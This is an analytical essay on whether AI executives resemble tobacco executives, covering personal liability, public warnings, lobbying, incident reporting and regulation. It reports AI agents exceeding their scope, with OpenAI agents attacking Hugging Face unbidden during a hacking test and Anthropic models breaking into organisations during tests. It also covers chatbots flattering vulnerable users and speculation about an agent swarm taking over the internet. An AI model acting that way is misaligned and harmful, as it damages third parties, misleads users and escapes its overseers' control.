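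Senator Hawley opened an inquiry in September 2026 into OpenAI's role in the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A year earlier, he chaired a hearing on chatbots at which Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified about their sons, but no AI executive appeared. The parents' testimony was powerful, but the 1994 tobacco hearing had its effect because the executives had to answer questions themselves.

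### The argument over personal and criminal liability

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, believes prosecutors and regulators don't need new laws to take action against AI executives. In an essay published after the White House hosted AI leaders in September 2026, she wrote that product-liability, negligence and consumer-protection rules already apply to AI companies, that executives can be personally liable for unlawful acts, and that criminal law covers the worst cases. She wanted state and federal authorities to act immediately on the attack on Hugging Face and similar breaches.

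Giorgos Tsetis, who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, thinks the law has a gap, as he explains in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He recalls running a company that sold hair-growth supplements and being personally responsible under the law for their safety. The responsibility kept him awake at night, which he considers a good thing. He says personal exposure makes managers worry about risks beyond the ones on a safety checklist. His support for personal liability is notable because an investor in AI companies has an obvious interest in light regulation.

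Khan and Tsetis describe different kinds of liability. Khan is right that an executive who takes part in a fraud or a crime has no special protection because his company makes AI. But supplements fall under the same federal food and drug law under which a supermarket president was convicted over rats in a warehouse. That law can hold executives responsible for violations they merely had the power to prevent, and no comparable law applies to AI executives. Tsetis would punish leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems from regulators. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

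Hiding problems from regulators is the easiest of these to criminalize. In June 2025 a federal judge sentenced two executives of Gree USA, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, to 38 and 40 months in prison for failing to report defective dehumidifiers to the Consumer Product Safety Commission and conspiring to defraud it. Prosecutors needed to show that the executives had a clear duty to report, knew of the defect, and stayed silent. They did not have to link the men to a particular fire or show that they wanted anyone to get hurt. A law requiring AI companies to report specified dangers, with personal penalties for concealing them, could work the same way.

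Convicting a leader for releasing a dangerous system would be much harder. Every large AI developer knows that its models sometimes give harmful answers, so knowing of some risk cannot be enough. Prosecutors would have to prove that the leader disregarded an unusually serious risk. For manslaughter, they would also have to show that the leader's decision caused a death. In the suicide and shooting cases, a user made the final decision, often after other failures by families, doctors or the police. That doesn't excuse an executive who overruled his safety staff, but it could easily leave a jury with reasonable doubt.

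Liability could also discourage honesty. Florida's request for an injunction quotes Altman's warnings at the United Nations. In *Garcia*, the judge treated reports by Google's researchers on the dangers of its models as support for the claim that Google knew Character.AI was defective. A cautious lawyer might advise executives to say less and researchers to put less in writing. The tobacco companies did much the same for decades, partly because any admission would have helped the people suing them.

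A rule like the one for food and drugs would reduce this problem, because executives could not escape liability by staying ignorant. But it would be harder to apply to chatbots. Inspectors can see whether a warehouse has rats, but there is no agreed standard for how often a chatbot may give a dangerous answer. OpenAI's leaders, who admit that they don't fully understand how their models work, might also argue that they were powerless to prevent a particular reply. A prosecutor could respond that they could have delayed the release.

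## Whether AI leaders who speak openly of risk fit the tobacco model

Several heads of AI companies have warned for years that their technology could kill huge numbers of people, so nobody can fairly accuse them of hiding that danger as tobacco executives hid the dangers of smoking. The accusation is stronger for products already on sale. An executive can warn senators about a catastrophe while his company assures parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, and that assurance is much closer to what the cigarette makers did.

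### What the leaders have said

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said publicly that AI would probably destroy the world, but that until then "there'll be great companies". A freelance journalist who collected such statements in the Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024 noted that Elon Musk had been warning of extinction for more than a decade.

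Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's line about humanity's existence and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, so Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, told the senators that jobs weren't Altman's worst fear and that they should find out what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". He asked Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful models.

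This answer was franker than those the tobacco executives gave Congress, though Altman needed prompting. He and other witnesses also gave senators reasons to regulate the industry lightly. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes how Altman linked AI development to American values by talking about small businesses. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

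Two weeks after Altman testified, he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The one-sentence statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories. The statement doesn't include any specific actions, so signing it didn't commit the companies to any.

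Amodei made the comparison with tobacco himself on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025. He said that AI companies that kept quiet about the dangers could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers, didn't talk about them and didn't prevent them. Speaking openly corrects only the first of the two failures he described. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he also replied to people who call Anthropic's approach "safety theater", saying that outsiders could already verify some of its claims, while others would depend on the future.

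Amodei (2026) went much further in September 2026, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. AI had begun helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also wanted governments to coordinate internationally.

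Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk also backed him, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could at most withhold new capabilities from the public.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recommended "limited rules" until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, which proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

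### Leaders who play the risk down

Most heads of large technology companies have sounded more like ordinary executives, playing down the risks of AI. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, told a reporter in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon.

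The Obsolete Newsletter also retells a story from the journalist Cade Metz that comes closer to the tobacco companies' public relations. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and urged him to tone down his warnings about AI, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This would fit the concealment model only if Zuckerberg believed the warnings, and nothing in the story suggests he did. He may have sincerely thought the fear was hysterical and wanted Musk to stop spreading it.

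Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous", two years after he had asked for a licensing agency. His views may have honestly changed, but OpenAI also had far more to lose from a licensing delay in 2025 than in 2023. The tobacco record gives good reason to consider that interest, since Bennett LeBow of Liggett acknowledged that smoking was addictive when his company faced bankruptcy.

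### Testing the model on three claims

The concealment model has four elements: private knowledge, public denial, delay and harm. Whether AI companies meet them depends on what they are accused of concealing.

| Claim | Private knowledge | Public denial | Delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | A belief that several leaders share with the public | Not from Altman, Amodei or Musk | Governments heard the warnings and still moved slowly | None on that scale |
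| ChatGPT is safe for minors | Partly shown | Reassurance, not outright denial | Parental controls came almost three years after launch | Deaths, with the cause in dispute |
| Companies report incidents promptly | Depends on the incident | Mostly silence | Weeks or months | Break-ins, and a shooting in which the link is disputed |

The tobacco model fits the claim about catastrophe worst. Cigarette makers had studies of real tumours, while AI leaders have forecasts that other experts dispute. The leaders' warnings also failed to produce much action, mostly for reasons other than company denial. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposed slowdown as an attempt to contain China. All four elements might still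 apply if a company concealed a narrower fact about catastrophe, such as an alarming test result for a particular model.

The claim about minors fits much better. Erie Meyer, former chief technologist of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, argues in *It’s Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (2026) that courts should ask what AI executives knew and when, as they did with tobacco executives. She says OpenAI knew before it widely released ChatGPT that its models tended to flatter users and reinforce their emotions.

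Meyer's example from Altman is weaker than she suggests. He told the *New Yorker* that a model which never said anything it was unsure of wouldn't have "the magic that people like so much", but he was talking about false answers, which are a different problem from flattering a suicidal teenager. Meyer also cites a study of leading chatbots, including Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's, in which people preferred the flattering versions even though these changed their behaviour for the worse. If so, the flattery that makes chatbots dangerous also helps sell them, as nicotine did for cigarettes.

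OpenAI has made some damaging admissions. On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That October it estimated that 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers adults as well as minors, and many of these people would have had such thoughts without ChatGPT, but it shows that OpenAI was measuring the problem by then.

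The important question for a court is when OpenAI learned that long conversations weakened its safeguards. If its managers knew in 2024, while the company was reassuring parents, the case would look a lot like the tobacco cases, but if they learned it from Adam Raine's death, it would look like carelessness. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's reassurances and published warnings, but no internal document that establishes when the managers knew.

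The claim about incidents has to be tested one incident at a time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without having learned of it from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It had nothing to conceal before then because it hadn't noticed what they were doing, so a charge of concealment would have to rest on the days after 20 July. OpenAI published the technical report 37 days later, on 26 August. That seems a reasonable time for a full investigation but would be far too long to leave a victim without a warning.

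Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Amodei described the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere as similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. The three months of silence count as concealment only if the company knew about the break-ins for part of that time. A company that monitors its systems badly may know of fewer incidents it could conceal, so a law that punishes only concealment could perversely favour it over a company that monitors them well.

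In 2026, a ChatGPT user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Meyer, OpenAI's systems had already flagged the user's account and worried employees had recommended intervening, but the company decided not to. As in the tobacco cases, a company kept quiet about what it knew and terrible harm followed, but knowing that someone has written about gun violence isn't the same as knowing they will shoot anyone. A company that reported every such conversation would send the police to many innocent people.

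In most of these cases, nobody has to tell the victims. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but to a state office rather than to the victims. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Meyer suggests a more modest duty. When OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, it explained the problem on its blog. She thinks it should have told each affected user which messages came from that version. American regulators required Flo, a period-tracking app that had passed users' information to Facebook and Google, to send similar notices.

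### Warnings and lobbying

Defenders of Altman and Amodei can reasonably say that the comparison with tobacco fails, at least for catastrophic risks, because both men have discussed those risks openly. The Obsolete Newsletter adds that if talk of extinction served the industry, Zuckerberg, Huang and Bezos should have joined in. An employee of a leading AI company told the newsletter's author that he had discussed the founders' concern with them in private and that it was usually genuine.

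But even sincere warnings can fail to change anything. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares documents by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that their concessions to risk have "no structural weight", because the plan to build advanced AI remains the same. Whether concessions change a company's plans is a good test, and Anthropic's results are mixed. Letting in outside evaluators is a real concession, but earlier in 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

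In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-run cyberattacks on hospitals and water systems, and asked governments to fund defences, including defensive AI. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes JB Branch of Public Citizen, who replied that the same industry had fought regulation for years. He said that if the threat justified urgent public spending, it also justified binding rules and independent oversight of the companies.

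Branch has a point, because a company loses nothing by issuing a warning that ends in a request for public money. But his description fits some companies better than others. In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI strongly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also backed a political fund that promotes industry-friendly policies. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts more of this, partly because people who rise to lead AI companies tend to believe in the benefits of building advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from it.

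In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to document such conduct systematically. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* publicised the work, led by Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, as evidence that AI companies use techniques similar to Big Tobacco's. The researchers listed 27 patterns by which companies influence or escape regulation, including lobbying, political donations, hiring former officials, ignoring existing laws and retaliating against whistleblowers. They found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles.

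The choice of articles affected the results a lot. The researchers drew 25 at random from articles they had already collected for their relevance to AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters reports from a systematic search around three global AI summits and the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles (40 percent) but in only about 2 of the 75 Reuters reports (3 percent). Reuters mostly reports public events, and much lobbying happens in private, so the true amount could be higher than either figure suggests.

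Deciding which patterns each article showed was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately, and they picked exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed every disagreement until they agreed or dropped the label, which would catch careless mistakes, but another team might well have settled on different labels. Some of the patterns, such as "hyping technologies" and complaining about unfair rules, are also so common that they would turn up in news about farmers or carmakers. Without comparing news about other industries, the study can't show that AI companies resemble tobacco companies more than any other powerful industry.

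Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. One of them, Zeerak Talat, told Holyrood (*AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’*, 2026) that they could not draw a causal link between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. I would use the study as a list of tactics to look for, not as evidence of how often AI companies use them.

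### Whether distant risks divert attention

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch thinks AI leaders' warnings about risk serve the same purpose that denial served for the tobacco industry. His best evidence is the timing of official concern. He points out that official documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

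He also notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. He doesn't claim that they met in secret like the tobacco chiefs. More likely, he writes, they saw how powerful the story of existential risk was and pushed ahead with it. Khlaaf similarly criticizes Anthropic for concentrating, since its first safety policy, on future catastrophes over the errors and misuse of existing chatbots. People have already used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data.

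The diversion argument is less convincing because attention to present harm has not declined. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes rules against discrimination by AI in hiring and lending. In 2026, when people were talking about extinction more than ever, nine American states sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to its users. Florida's attorney general even used Altman's warnings about future AI to support a case about children.

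The study of corporate influence also provides some evidence against diversion. Birhane's team found that the most common justifications for weaker rules were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 percent of the articles, and that it is red tape, in 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest were also frequent. These are old arguments that any industry could use. If companies avoided regulation mainly by talking about extinction, extinction would probably be among the leading justifications, at least in articles about AI summits.

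Another suspicion is that the warnings help particular companies. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who worked for Meta for many years, accused Anthropic of using the warnings to get rules that would suppress freely available models. LeCun had his own interest, since Meta published such models. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a letter in which the British politician Darren Jones wrote that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw "marketing hype", but that "either way, governments must now step in". That is sensible, because a regulator who can inspect the models doesn't need to know whether Amodei is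 sincere.

### From concealment to recklessness

Critics can also turn the leaders' openness against them. Someone who says publicly that his product might cause a catastrophe can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen it. If he sells it anyway, the natural charge is recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Meyer comes close to this argument when she asks whether AI companies knowingly preserve commercial value at the expense of safety. So does Amodei, who wrote in September that building AI too fast "is reckless".

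American judges sometimes judge carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company should take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm.

When a precaution only lowers the probability of harm, its cost should be compared with that reduction multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on a delay for more tests, which would lower the chance of a $300 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. The delay would prevent an expected loss of 0.01 × $300 billion = $3 billion, so a careful company would pay for it. Amodei, the head of an AI company, has estimated the size of the harm at "hundreds of billions", but nobody has a comparably good estimate of the probability. A person injured by carelessness can also sue for damages only after the injury happens, which is little help if the injury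 is a catastrophe.

The leaders would answer that the risk is justified. Amodei says that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. Judges don't usually excuse harmful acts because a competitor would have done the same. But jurors deciding whether a risk was justified might well consider medical advances and the danger from rivals. They would also have to distinguish the model at issue in the case from the much more powerful ones the executive was warning about.

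A charge based on leaders' public statements would also fall on the wrong people first. Amodei would face it before Huang, who told a reporter he had never once worried about AI. Proving negligence is fairer in this respect because it depends on what a reasonable company would have known and done, so an executive can't escape it by sounding optimistic in public. For recklessness, what an executive's own safety staff told him before a release would be much better evidence than his speeches.

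### How candour works in court

A company usually can't exclude its own executive's statements as hearsay when a plaintiff uses them against it. The warnings are therefore useful evidence that the company could foresee a danger, especially when they are specific. Altman's statement that AI might cause significant harm to the world has little bearing on a teenager's conversation with ChatGPT, while OpenAI's admission about long conversations describes almost exactly what the Raines allege.

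Candour can also protect a company, as the printed warning on cigarette packs protected tobacco companies. But a warning protects a company only against claims by people who received it and could understand the danger from it. A parent who has heard that AI may one day threaten humanity hasn't learned that a chatbot may discuss methods of suicide with her son. A hospital attacked by an AI agent didn't choose to use the agent, so it accepted no risk. Even when the plaintiff is an adult who chose to use the product, a warning is often not a complete defence to a claim that the company could have designed a safer one.

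Deception claims depend on whether the warnings correct the advertising. OpenAI can argue that anyone who follows the news knows what its chief executive thinks about AI, but people reasonably give more weight to what a company tells them about a particular product than to its views on the future of civilisation.

Investors are the people most likely to have read the warnings. If Anthropic sells shares, it will have to describe its risks to buyers, and a full description makes it much harder for them to claim later that the company deceived them. The description also has to be up to date. Facebook once warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that warning because it presented a past event as a hypothetical risk, and the Supreme Court left the ruling in place the next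 year. An AI company would take the same legal risk if it warned that its agents could attack other companies when they had already done so.

### Future harm, rivals and requests for regulation

Tobacco companies concealed harm to people who were already sick, and the lawsuits mainly sought compensation for them or the states that treated them. The catastrophe that Amodei describes has no victims yet, so damages are the wrong remedy, and inspections, licences and limits on development are more suitable. The tobacco precedent fits current harm to teenagers much better because there are injured people, records of what the product did and companies that can pay.

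Competition also makes a slowdown hard for AI companies. A cigarette maker that admitted the danger risked lawsuits, but it didn't have to fear that a competitor would use the delay to build something more dangerous. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic is part of this problem. He thinks being ahead gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, which pushes others to race, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that an example set from second place would have some effect, but less.

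A company that slows down alone may lose its influence, so AI leaders have a better excuse for carrying on than the tobacco chiefs did. But the excuse holds only if they support rules that would bind every company. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to set voluntary standards together in the meantime. The tobacco companies began cooperating at a meeting to protect cigarettes from scientific evidence. An agreement to slow AI would have the opposite purpose, but outsiders would need access to the companies to be sure of that.

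Requests for regulation are weaker evidence of good faith than they seem, because Philip Morris also asked for regulation while privately insisting on keeping its preemption defence. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei, by contrast, publicly opposes broad preemption of state AI laws and presents his five principles as a minimum. Anthropic's lobbying when Congress drafts a bill will be better evidence than either essay.
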